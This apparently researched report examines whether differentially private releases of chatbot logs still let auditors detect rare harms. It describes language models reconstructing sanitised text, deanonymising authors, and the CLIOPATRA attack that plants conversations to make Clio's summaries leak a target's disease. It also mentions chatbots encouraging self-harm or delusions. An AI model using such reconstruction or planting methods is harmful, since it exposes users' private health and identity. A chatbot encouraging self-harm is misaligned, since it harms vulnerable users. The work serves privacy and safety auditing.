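Meisenbacher and colleagues replaced collocations, which are common groups of two or three words, as single units, so that "I think" might become another short phrase. A text then has fewer units to replace, so each can have a larger share of the total ε, and the output no longer has exactly the same length as the original. At a base setting of ε = 10, accuracy on film-review sentences rose from 57% with single words to 85% with groups. But the two methods used different embeddings, so some of that improvement may come from weaker noise.

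Here too, the text regained private information along with useful information. On company reviews at the same setting, a classifier trained on text sanitised in groups scored 93 for sentiment, close to the 98 it scored on original text. An attacker trained on the same sanitised text scored 67 for the reviewer's gender, compared with 69 on the originals.

### Language models that restore the text

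A language model can use the surrounding words to guess the original words, as it can with randomised characters. Two studies measured how well this works on sanitised text.

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, applied MADLIB to 284 short Wikipedia passages about events. They showed each language model a sanitised text with its original and asked it to restore the other passages. They counted an attack as a success if the model recovered at least one detail, such as a name, place, date or number, that MADLIB had removed. In the table, the second figure in each pair is the average share of removed details that the model recovered.

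| Model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% / 1% | 77% / 27% | 94% / 56% |
| GPT-4o | 6% / 0.7% | 65% / 17% | 91% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% / 0.6% | 60% / 12% | 82% / 32% |

The success rates overstate the attack's strength, because recovering a single number or date counted as success. Even at ε = 12, only 55% of the details that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added were in the original. The passages were also probably in the models' training data, and the instructions encouraged the models to recall them. One sanitised passage on the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest still contained "eurovision", "2014" and "danish", so a model that knew the event could fill in the winner's name.

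Pang and colleagues also trained smaller models specifically to undo the noise and tested them on passages the models had not seen, as would be the case with private chats. At ε = 12 the best of these models succeeded on 64% of passages and recovered 18% of the details. It did about as well on Wikipedia text from its training data, so it seems to have relied more on context than on memory.

*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) tested four mechanisms: SanText+, MADLIB, a variant of MADLIB with differently shaped noise, and 1-Diffractor. It applied them to 17,295 Yelp reviews, 709 posts from a mental-health forum and 12,283 Enron emails. The attacker sanitises three similar texts, shows a language model the original and sanitised versions, and asks it to restore the remaining sanitised texts. The researchers ran the attack with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama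 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers measured whether the restored text was closer in meaning to the original than the sanitised text was, rather than counting recovered details. It almost always was. On the forum posts, with SanText+ at a base ε of 1 per word, GPT-4o mini raised the average similarity from 0.45 to 0.68. The researchers also ranked all the sanitised posts by their similarity to each original. The true match was about 53rd on average before restoration and about 13th afterwards, so the model had recovered something specific to each post.

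A rise in similarity doesn't always mean that. With MADLIB at the same setting, Llama raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.41, but the average rank of the true match didn't improve. The model probably wrote typical forum posts, which resemble forum posts in general. An auditor who read them would learn about the forum but nothing about the user.

Restoring sanitised text with GPT-4o mini made authors easier to identify in some cases and harder in others. For an attacker who had trained on original Enron emails, restoration raised accuracy from 7% to 18% with SanText+ at a base ε of 1, compared with 38% on unsanitised emails. On Yelp, the language model replaced the authors' style with its own, which made them harder to identify. With MADLIB at a base ε of 1, an attacker who had trained on sanitised reviews identified 74% of authors, but one who trained and tested on restored reviews identified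 only 26%.

The researchers therefore propose using restoration as a defence. The company would sanitise its texts at a fairly low ε, have several language models rewrite them, choose the model that best balances privacy and usefulness, and release only the rewritten texts. Rewriting does not weaken the guarantee, because of the post-processing property, and it hides the exact length of each text.

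If the company shows the language model real pairs of original and sanitised conversations, or uses the original logs to decide which model works best, it is using the private data again and the property no longer covers the whole procedure. It could avoid this by using public text to choose the examples and settings.

The defence may be worse for an auditor than the attack, because the model can invent details. One Enron email mentioned having "class all day" on a Saturday. SanText+ at a base ε of 3 turned this into "systematically headache day", and GPT-4o mini then wrote that "poor Hannibal got a terrible headache". In a medical chat, an auditor could easily mistake an invented headache for a real symptom. She would do better to receive the sanitised text and restore it herself, since the privacy guarantee is the same and she can see which passages are doubtful.

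The auditor can run the same attack as the snooper. The company should tell her which mechanism and ε it used, and she can sanitise public conversations to make her own examples. Any context that helps a snooper recover a diagnosis may also help her recover the chatbot's advice about it. Newer language models should help both, but probably not equally, because the snooper may know his target's job, town and relatives, and can check each guess against them.

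The auditor's difficulty with rare words extends to whole replies. If a chatbot encourages self-harm and the mechanism damages the reply, a model may well restore it as the supportive answer that chatbots normally give. But if the auditor tells the model to look for encouragement of self-harm, it may find some in a harmless reply.

### What classifiers can still detect

An auditor could skip restoration and train a classifier directly on sanitised text, but how well this works depends on the task. Arnold and colleagues compared several tasks with MADLIB set so that about 90% of words had plausible substitutes. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% in telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and from 82% to 53% in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for recognising ungrammatical sentences fell from 0.58 to 0.02, where 0 is no better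 than guessing.

Sentiment is often spread over many words, so some of the evidence survives. Judging whether a reply confirms or contradicts a user's delusion is closer to the second task, because the answer can depend on one word. Sanitised text may therefore be good enough to sort conversations by topic or mood but too damaged to judge what the chatbot asserted.

Of the datasets in these studies, the mental-health forum comes closest to a safety test. Each post belongs to one of four classes: depression, anxiety, trauma, or suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A classifier trained on the original posts classified 71.8% of the test posts correctly. Accuracy was 63.4% after MADLIB at a base ε of 1, and 73.2% after 1-Diffractor at a base ε of 2.

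These differences are tiny. The test set was a tenth of 709 posts, or about 71, so the three scores correspond to 51, 45 and 52 correct answers. The 63.4% score was identical in three separate training runs and appeared again with other mechanisms, so the classifier had probably learned nothing and put every post in the largest class. Unless that class was self-harm, the classifier would have missed every self-harm post.

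Several restored versions of the posts scored exactly 53.5%, or 38 out of 71, also with no variation between runs. Sanitising a post doesn't change its label, so if both scores come from always choosing the largest class, the two test sets must have contained different posts. In that case, some of the apparent loss of usefulness from restoration came from how the researchers happened to divide the data.

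The researchers give only overall scores, not the share of self-harm posts that the classifier found. None of the studies described here reports recall for a rare harmful class such as threats or self-harm, and none used chatbot logs. Overall scores can't replace recall, because if one conversation in a thousand concerns self-harm, a classifier that never detects it is still right 99.9% of the time.

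## Calculating whether rare harmful episodes can still be detected

Part of the answer can be calculated without an experiment. The definition of differential privacy limits how well any detector can perform, and for uniform word replacement, a formula gives the chance that a phrase survives. The calculations here again use a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

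### Two limits on any detector

Suppose the company protects whole conversations, so that any conversation is a neighbour of any other. A detector is a rule for deciding whether to flag a released output. It can be a list of keywords, a panel of clinicians or a future language model. Its recall is again the chance that it flags a harmful conversation, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags a harmless one.

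The definition holds for every set S of outputs, so S can be the set that the detector flags. This gives

recall ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate.

S can also be the set that the detector leaves alone. A harmless conversation lands there with probability 1 − false-alarm rate, and a harmful one with probability 1 − recall, so

1 − false-alarm rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − recall).

Both inequalities hold for every pair of a harmful and a harmless conversation, and so for the averages over all pairs. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved the converse, that if every detector satisfies both inequalities for all neighbours, the mechanism is ε-differentially private. A company can't avoid these limits by choosing a different ε-differentially private mechanism.

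At ε = 1, the upper inequality means that a detector with 90% recall must have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.9/2.718, or 33%. The stricter lower inequality requires 1 − false-alarm rate ≤ 2.718 × 0.1, so the detector must flag at least 73% of harmless conversations. The table repeats the calculation for larger values of ε.

| ε per conversation | Lowest false-alarm rate at 90% recall | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
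|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 728,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 2 | 26% | 261,000 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6,100 | 1 in 68 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 300 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 41 | 69% |

At ε = 1, reviewers would have to check about 728,000 original conversations to find 90 harmful ones, which would take about 61,000 hours at five minutes each. If they picked conversations at random, they would have to check about 900,000 to find the same number, so using the release reduces the work by about a fifth. The noise-free classifier described earlier, with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, is possible only if ε is at least ln 900, or about 6.8.

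Half of the flags are right only if true and false flags are equally common. Since harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, recall must be 9,999 times the false-alarm rate. By the upper inequality, this requires e^ε ≥ 9,999, or ε ≥ 9.2.

The same arithmetic applies to a snooper's guesses about a user. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the user has a rare disease. At ε = 9.2, a single output could raise that to 50% without violating the guarantee.

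These are best cases for the auditor. A mechanism reaches them only if it uses its whole ε on her question and reveals nothing else. Randomised response does this if the company first labels each conversation as harmful or not and then randomises that label. At ε = 1, it gives 73% recall and a 27% false-alarm rate. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, show that no private yes/no answer can have both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate. If two neighbouring inputs have different correct answers, the mechanism errs on at least one of them with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1.

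*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) indicates roughly how close real detectors come to the limit. The experiment randomised social networks thousands of times and had detectors guess whether one particular link had been in the original. With randomised response on a network of 34 karate-club members, the simplest detector, which only checked whether the link was in the output, came close to the limit. Its error rates implied an average privacy loss of at least 0.93 at ε = 1 and 4.6 at ε = 5. With PrivGraph, which rebuilds a network from private summaries, no detector showed a loss above 0.43 at ε = 5. Stronger detectors might exist, but an auditor can't assume that a large ε will give her the detection rates in the table.

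### A known phrase in randomised text

Word-level mechanisms usually provide a much weaker guarantee than whole-conversation privacy. At ε = 1 per token, if two conversations differ in 20 tokens, the probabilities that they produce the same output can differ by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. This limit hardly restricts a detector that looks for a 20-token phrase. Whether the phrase is detectable depends on how the mechanism distributes its randomness.

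Suppose a regulator receives a complaint quoting a dangerous 20-token reply and wants to find other users who got the same reply. The company has released its logs under uniform replacement, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and k = 1. The formula for the share of tokens kept gives an average of about 0.001 surviving tokens out of 20 at ε = 1, and about 6 at ε = 10.

At ε = 1 the search is hopeless. The regulator's software slides the phrase along a 1,000-token log and counts matching tokens at each of 981 positions. Random replacements alone produce about 0.4 matches per log, hundreds of times more than the phrase itself contributes. No better software would help. For a single token, the output probabilities for any two originals differ so little that a detector's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most (e^ε − 1)/(m − 1 + e^ε), where m is the vocabulary size. For n tokens the gap is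 at most n times as large:

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ n (e^ε − 1)/(m − 1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 this is 0.07 percentage points for a 20-token phrase and 3.4 points for a 1,000-token conversation in which every token is different. Randomising text at ε = 1 per token therefore protects whole conversations much better than the nominal total ε of 1,000 suggests, but for the same reason it leaves the text almost useless for detection.

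At ε = 10, flagging any log in which at least three of the phrase's 20 tokens match when the phrase is lined up with one position in the log catches 97% of the logs that contain it. A log that shares no tokens with the phrase triggers a false alarm by chance about three times in a billion. Real logs do share tokens with it, however, and a harmless sentence with five of the 20 in the same places would trigger a false alarm 17% of the time, so the software should give more weight to rare tokens.

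But a snooper can run the same search. The secrets researchers selected from the Enron emails were 10 to 40 tokens long, about the length of this phrase. If a husband suspects his wife told a chatbot about an affair, and can guess a sentence she typed, the software has the same 97% chance of finding it. He will also get fewer false alarms because he is checking one person's logs instead of a million.

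At some values of ε, an auditor can find long texts whose exact wording is known, while a snooper usually can't find a known sentence. Suppose many users copy the same 200-token prompt from a website to get round a chatbot's safeguards. At ε = 7, the mechanism keeps 2.1% of tokens, or about four of the 200. Requiring three matches would catch about 80% of the copies, with roughly eight false alarms per million logs that share no words with the prompt. The same test would find a 20-token secret less than 1% of the time. The words that come through unchanged can still reveal private facts, however. If a snooper expects either "epilepsy" or "asthma" and sees "epilepsy", he has evidence of about 1,100 to 1 for epilepsy.

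### Unlisted harms and long patterns

The regulator knew all 20 words of the phrase, so three surviving words were enough for her to find it. An auditor looking for harms that nobody has listed has no known phrase to search for. At ε = 10, 69% of the words in a conversation are random, and the auditor has to work out what it was about without knowing which ones. If the harm depends on three particular words, as in a reply that names a drug, a dose and a second drug that must not be combined with it, all three survive only 2.9% of the time. At ε = 13 they all survive 72% of the time, but most of the user's private words are then readable too.

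An auditor could ask a language model to search for thousands of conceivable harms, but the search would miss any that nobody had thought of. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice to 50 people will also probably phrase it in 50 ways, and the software can't count these paraphrases together unless it can already recognise what each one means.

Patterns spread over several turns are even harder to detect, because the auditor has to recognise most of the turns and see how they connect. Suppose a chatbot agrees a little more with a user's delusion in each of eight replies, and the auditor can interpret any one randomised reply correctly 70% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will interpret all eight correctly only about 6% of the time.

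Literal repetition is an exception, as in the conversation where ChatGPT made the same offer of help for eight turns. At ε = 10, each word of such an offer has a 95% chance of surviving in at least one of the eight copies. The auditor wouldn't need to know the wording beforehand, because two randomised copies of a 20-token sentence agree in about two places on average, and unrelated sentences almost never do.

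Repetition across conversations can also help detection. Suppose the company releases one randomised harm flag per conversation at ε = 1 and shows which flags belong to the same user. A user with 30 harmful conversations will have about 22 flags that read yes, compared with about 8 for a user with 30 harmless ones. Selecting users with at least 19 would catch about nine in ten of those whose conversations were all harmful, and only about 3 in 100,000 of the harmless users. But the total ε for each user is 30, so the randomisation no longer gives meaningful protection against revealing whether their conversations were harmful.

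### Estimating a rate

An auditor who only wants to know how common a harm is can do much better. The size of the improvement depends on whether noise is added before or after the company classifies the conversations, and on who adds it.

Suppose a perfect classifier first marks each conversation as harmful or harmless, and the company then applies randomised response to each mark separately. For a rare harm, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

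√(e^ε) / ((e^ε − 1) √n),

where n is the number of conversations. At ε = 1 this is 0.96/√n. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%, the standard error has to be 0.00002, so n must be about (0.96/0.00002)², or 2.3 billion. A service with a billion weekly users would need two or three conversations from each of them. On one million conversations, the standard error would be 960 cases, and the true number is 100.

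If the company instead counts the marks and randomises only the total, the noise is as small as in the earlier central count of users with plans for self-harm. At ε = 1, the auditor learns that there were 100 cases, give or take 1.4. If each user has at most one mark, the privacy guarantee covers each user as a whole. If the million conversations are a sample from a larger set, sampling adds an error of about 10 cases, so the privacy noise hardly matters.

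Randomising the words and looking for the harm afterwards is by far the worst option. Even in the easiest case, where the harm always shows up as one known token in one known place, random replacement produces that token in about one conversation in 50,000, and the few genuine instances that survive have to be distinguished from these. The standard error is then about 130/√n at ε = 1. The table gives the number of conversations needed in each case for a standard error of 20%.

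| What the company randomises at ε = 1 | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 250,000 |
| The total number of marks | 270,000 |
| Each conversation's mark | 2.3 billion |
| The words, with a one-token harm | 42 trillion |

Classifying first therefore reduces the number of conversations needed by a factor of about 18,000, even if the company still randomises each result separately. Because a mark has two possible values and a token has 50,000, a mark is far more likely to keep its true value at the same ε. Classifying first also protects more, since ε = 1 covers the whole conversation in the third row but only a single token in the last.

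The classifier still makes errors. In the noise-free example, there were about 1,090 flags for 100 real cases, so a count of flags with an error of only 1.4 would be far from the number of real cases. Someone with access to the text has to check the flags before they are counted, and the auditor needs a way to test that work. She also gets no episode to read. The two limits still apply to anything the release reveals about one conversation, however accurate the classifier is.

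### Research on private outlier detection

Database researchers faced this conflict when they tried to find unusual records, such as fraudulent payments or malignant tumours, without exposing anyone's data. In *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015) called outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", because an outlier is a record that stands out and differential privacy hides whether any given record is in the data. Their method therefore reports how many outliers there are and which combinations of attributes contain the most, without identifying individual outliers.

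Even counting the outliers was difficult. An outlier is a record with fewer than k others within a given distance, so removing one record can leave many of its neighbours one short and turn them all into outliers. One record can change the count by 2k + 1 when there is a single attribute and by 5k + 1 when there are two, and the upper bound grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The method therefore adjusts the noise to the actual data, in which such extreme cases are rare, and allows a small probability of failure, δ.

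For conversation logs, this means that listed and unlisted harms differ even when the auditor wants only a count. A chatbot's encouragement of self-harm is harmful regardless of what other users' conversations contain, so one user changes the count by at most 1. But a search for conversations unlike all others compares each one with the whole collection, so one user's data can change whether many of them qualify.

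Asif and colleagues kept the aim of identifying individual outliers but relaxed the definition of privacy to one they call sensitive privacy. A record counts as sensitive if it is normal, or would become normal after at most k records were added or removed. Two databases are neighbours only if they differ in a sensitive record, so ordinary records get the full guarantee. Beyond that range, protection weakens the further a record is from normal. A trusted holder of the data answers the queries. In a chat service, someone who asks for help with a common illness would have full protection, while the only user with an unusual delusion would have little.

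*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) explicitly divides people into a protected group and a targeted one, such as terrorists or people infected with a dangerous disease. An agency already knows who contacts whom, but can find out whether someone is a target only through a costly investigation. The algorithm starts from known targets, investigates their contacts, and then uses a closeness score with added noise to decide whom to investigate next. Anyone who later sees the list of discovered targets can learn little about a protected person's contacts. The guarantee doesn't hide who is a target or which targets know each other.

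*PCOR* (Shafieinejad, Kerschbaum and Ilyas, 2021) allows the data owner to name the outlier and considers the privacy risk to the people used for comparison. For example, if only one chief executive lives in Ottawa's diplomatic district, describing someone's salary as unusual among chief executives and lawyers there reveals that she is in the data. The method chooses the comparison group at random, with a preference for informative groups. An auditor who publishes one user's case with that user's consent might similarly expose other users by comparing the case with theirs.

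Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla (2021), in *Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning*, avoid the conflict by building a differentially private model of normal records from a reference collection, then using it to score new records, which get no protection. A company could give an auditor such a model of ordinary conversations, and she could use it to score logs that users have donated, but it wouldn't help her search the company's own logs.

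*DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an outside audit, because its analyst is an outsider who may not see the original data. The relaxed definitions don't transfer directly to this setting, it notes, because the owner has to know which records are harmless before it can protect only those. Instead, over several rounds, the owner sends noisy extracts, the analyst uses them to estimate the data's distribution, and the owner uses that estimate to concentrate the protection on records that are probably harmless. Compared with ordinary Laplace noise and another existing method, this improved detection accuracy by 300–600% on network and building-monitoring data, and by 0–100% on parking data. The data were counts, not text, and the guarantee can fail in a small share of cases.

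An AI company is better placed than the owners in that study because it can run its own classifier on the originals. But if the company decides which conversations are harmless and scrambles only those, the auditor will be able to read clearly only the conversations the company has already recognised as harmful. She would learn little about the failures the company missed or preferred to overlook, and finding those is a main reason for an outside audit.

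Some recent privacy methods deliberately obscure rare records, which are the ones an auditor looking for harmful episodes needs to find. *AlignDP* (2025), a design for collecting usage data from language models, applies randomised response to common events and hides the signal of rare ones. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of unusual records on synthetic data, because attacks succeed more often against people who stand out, such as a patient with a rare combination of diseases.

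The evidence for that concern is mixed. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tested attacks that try to identify which records a text generator was trained on. On one dataset, without differential privacy, an attack with a 5% false positive rate identified 50% of the unusual records and 12% of randomly chosen ones. On the other two datasets, unusual records were slightly harder to distinguish overall than ordinary ones without differential privacy, but slightly easier at ε = 4. Where unusual people do face a greater risk, a careful company has a reason to obscure the conversations that an auditor of rare harms wants to see.

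### Hiding who, but not what

All these limits follow from treating harmful and harmless conversations as neighbours. A defender of randomised logs can object that this definition is unnecessary, because an auditor needs to know what happened but not whom it happened to, which is what an attacker wants to learn. If two logs were neighbours only when they described the same events involving different people, the company could hide the person's identity at a small ε and leave the description of events unchanged. A harmful conversation would then not be a neighbour of a harmless one, and neither inequality would restrict the detector.

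Differential privacy can be defined to protect only the private parts of a text. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) introduced a policy function, which marks each token as private or public. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the private tokens of one text. In an example from *Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi, Shea and colleagues, 2022), "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours, but "Hi there" and "Hello there" are not. Both papers use this definition to train language models, but a company could apply the same rule to released text and randomise only the private tokens.

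This would probably work well for some harms. Even with every name and figure replaced, an auditor could judge the spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, because its fault doesn't depend on who asked for it. Logs of AI agents on test tasks may not involve any private person. The approach is more doubtful for conversations about people's lives, where the policy function has to separate identity from events.

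Shi and colleagues show how hard that is with four automatic detectors of private tokens, which they tried on Bob's question to Alice from the divorce example: "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?" The two milder detectors look for names, places, dates and the like, and they leave this sentence unchanged. The stricter two remove pronouns, subjects and objects, and the strictest also removes verbs, leaving only "are", "to", "about", "of the" and labels for the missing words. This hides the divorce from a snooper, but an auditor couldn't tell what the question was about either.

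As with the replacement of names and places, the guarantee fails for any private token the detector misses. Shi and colleagues suggest checking by hand, or sampling the text to estimate how many tokens were missed and then adding a little noise for those. They acknowledge that the resulting ε is an empirical estimate of the privacy loss, not a proven limit.

Even if every name were removed, the writer's habits of phrasing would remain. In 2022 tests by Mattern and colleagues, these habits survived even when a mechanism replaced words throughout the text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that current language models can name many authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Chat messages give the models less text to work with. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) assembled 172,509 real conversations by 25,357 users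 of one chat service, and the median conversation contained only 45 words from the user. But there were about seven conversations per user, and if a company links them to help the auditor, anyone else who sees the logs can combine them too. Paraphrasing the user's messages would hide more of the style but lose the exact wording.

What happened to someone can also reveal who they are. *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (2018), which tried to disguise authors while keeping a text's topic recognisable, gives the example of a first-hand account of breaking the record for the highest free-fall jump. Changing the wording cannot disguise the author of such an account. The paper concludes that disguise works only where several people write about similar things.

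Recent tests on real transcripts support this. Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work with AI and published the transcripts after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that descriptions of research projects were often enough to find a scientist's published paper, which narrowed down who the interviewee was and sometimes identified that person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covered all 1,250 transcripts, and its first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 (9.9%), though a candidate isn't a confirmed identity. Scientists are also easier to find than most people because they publish. But the details that identified them were part of what the interviews were about, and a policy that hides only "who" would leave those details in place.

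The bus driver's chat has the same problem. To judge whether "It is not safe to drive" was good advice, an auditor needs to know that the user has epilepsy and drives. Colleagues at a small bus company could probably guess who he is from those two facts.

Many of the episodes that matter most to auditors are also the most sensitive in the logs. A record that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal plan also reveals that the user planned suicide. Asi and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a student's parents and teachers could never learn whether he had ever sent a curse word. An auditor who asks whether a chatbot ever encouraged a particular user to self-harm is asking the same kind of question.

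The relaxed definitions don't solve this problem, because they remove protection from the people the search is meant to find. Kearns and colleagues defend this for terrorists, and Asif and colleagues note that European data-protection law allows for giving up privacy in cases of illegal activity. But the targets in a chatbot audit are often victims, who have done nothing to forfeit their privacy. If a company leaves their messages readable, it excludes people it has already harmed from the privacy guarantee. Marking those messages as private instead makes a conversation about suicide a neighbour of one about a bad week at work, so both limits on the detector apply again.

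## Releasing statistics, summaries or synthetic conversations instead

A company can run software on its intact logs and release the results instead of the text, randomised or not. The results could be descriptions of what groups of users talk about, invented conversations that resemble the real ones, or counts of harms on an agreed list. If the company adds noise, it does so after the analysis, which makes counts far more accurate than randomising the words first. But the auditor gets no record of any actual conversation.

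### Clio and its informal protections

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is the best-documented tool for describing conversations in groups. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. An embedding model turns each answer into a point, with similar answers close together, and the k-means algorithm sorts the points into clusters. Another language model writes a title and a short description based on a sample of each cluster. Analysts browse the descriptions without opening any conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

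Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The models are instructed to leave out private details, both when they summarise a conversation and when they describe a cluster. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. These layers don't provide a formal privacy guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues considered difficult to give for rich text descriptions.

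On 19,476 invented chats whose topics were known, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It has also found harms that nobody had listed. In one large cluster, many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be a coordinated spam operation. Comparing clusters with the scores of Anthropic's safety classifiers also showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

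However, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety work, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. An outside auditor who received only the protected version would therefore have a weaker tool than the one that caught the spammers. Tamkin and colleagues also say Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

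### What outside researchers received in 2026

Anthropic (2026) has since let outsiders design their own studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups wrote the questions and received only the clusters and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say over the findings.

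Results depend heavily on how a question is worded, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, where they could check the answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

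Anthropic also altered or withheld clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up only 2–3% of the clusters it reviewed, but a safety auditor would probably want to see them first.

Clusters are also a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where there is none. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour clear statements of harm, so a cluster's title can sound worse than the typical conversation in it. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends estimating rates with fixed categories, like the severity levels that Sharma and colleagues used. The three pilot studies concerned how people share work with Claude, how they feel while using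 it, and how much time it saves programmers, and none set out to measure a rare harm.

### An attack on the informal protections

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a different threat, in which an outsider plants conversations to make the system reveal someone else's. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. One version of the attack produced an answer only when its confidence was high. When Clio ran on Qwen models, this version produced answers for 65% of targets, and 98% of those answers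 were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, it produced answers for 17% of targets, all of them correct. A model given only the known facts named the right disease for 22% of targets.

In a later test, the attack extracted diseases from 163 cluster descriptions, and the model used for the final privacy check passed all of them.

The attack was less successful on larger collections. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it extracted the disease for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such attacks impractical because planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic, and because it reveals the sampling period only after a study ends. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's details in advance.

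Sampling makes it hard to attack a particular person. Suppose a study uses one conversation in a thousand and drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. An attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get enough of them into the sample, and the target's conversation would still be absent 999 times out of 1,000. But this protection depends on the sampling rate and the attacker's resources, and Anthropic can't give a figure for the remaining risk that holds against every attack.

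### Urania, a version with a formal guarantee

Researchers at Google set out to supply such a figure. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, rebuilt the process so that differential privacy covers everything it releases:

1. A language model summarises each conversation in one sentence of up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the sentence into a point.
2. A private version of k-means adds noise while it looks for clusters and releases only their centres. Each conversation belongs to the nearest centre, but the list of which conversation went where stays secret.
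3. The software adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold, τ.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the count of every keyword on the list and keeps those with the highest noisy counts.
5. A language model writes a title and a two-sentence description from these keywords alone.

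Steps 2, 3 and 4 use ε_c, ε_size and ε_hist. The privacy theorem states that the whole procedure is differentially private with

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist

and the failure margin δ of the clustering step. The theorem protects single conversations, not everything a user wrote. Step 4 uses its ε only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. Step 5 uses none, by the post-processing property. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, point out that the model writing the description never sees a conversation, so instructions hidden in one cannot make it reveal another.

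Step 4 seems to need more noise than the proof allows for. If the software draws a fixed number of conversations from a larger cluster, removing one conversation can bring another into the sample, so up to ten keyword counts can change instead of five. In a cluster only slightly larger than the sample, the privacy loss can approach 2ε_hist. Deciding independently at random whether to include each conversation would solve the problem.

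Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, another public collection of conversations, and compared it with a simplified, non-private imitation of Clio. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the non-private summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The totals in the table include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list from the private conversations.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage |
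|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Urania loses most of its topics before its privacy guarantee becomes strong. It produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting but about 300 at a total ε of 5, which still lets the probability of an output differ by a factor of up to 148.

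The remaining descriptions are vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language-model judges still preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time. This preference is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judges scored each summary separately.

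The evidence that Urania protects people better than Clio in practice comes mainly from Annamalai and colleagues' attack. In this comparison, the attack's confident answers were always right against Clio, but only 15–51% were right against Urania at ε = 25, depending on the language model. At ε = 50, 58–100% were right. Liu and colleagues' own test gave a much less clear result. A detector tried to tell whether one sensitive conversation was among 100, and scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against an imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. With only 200 runs, chance alone moves such a score by about 0.04, so the difference may be due to chance.

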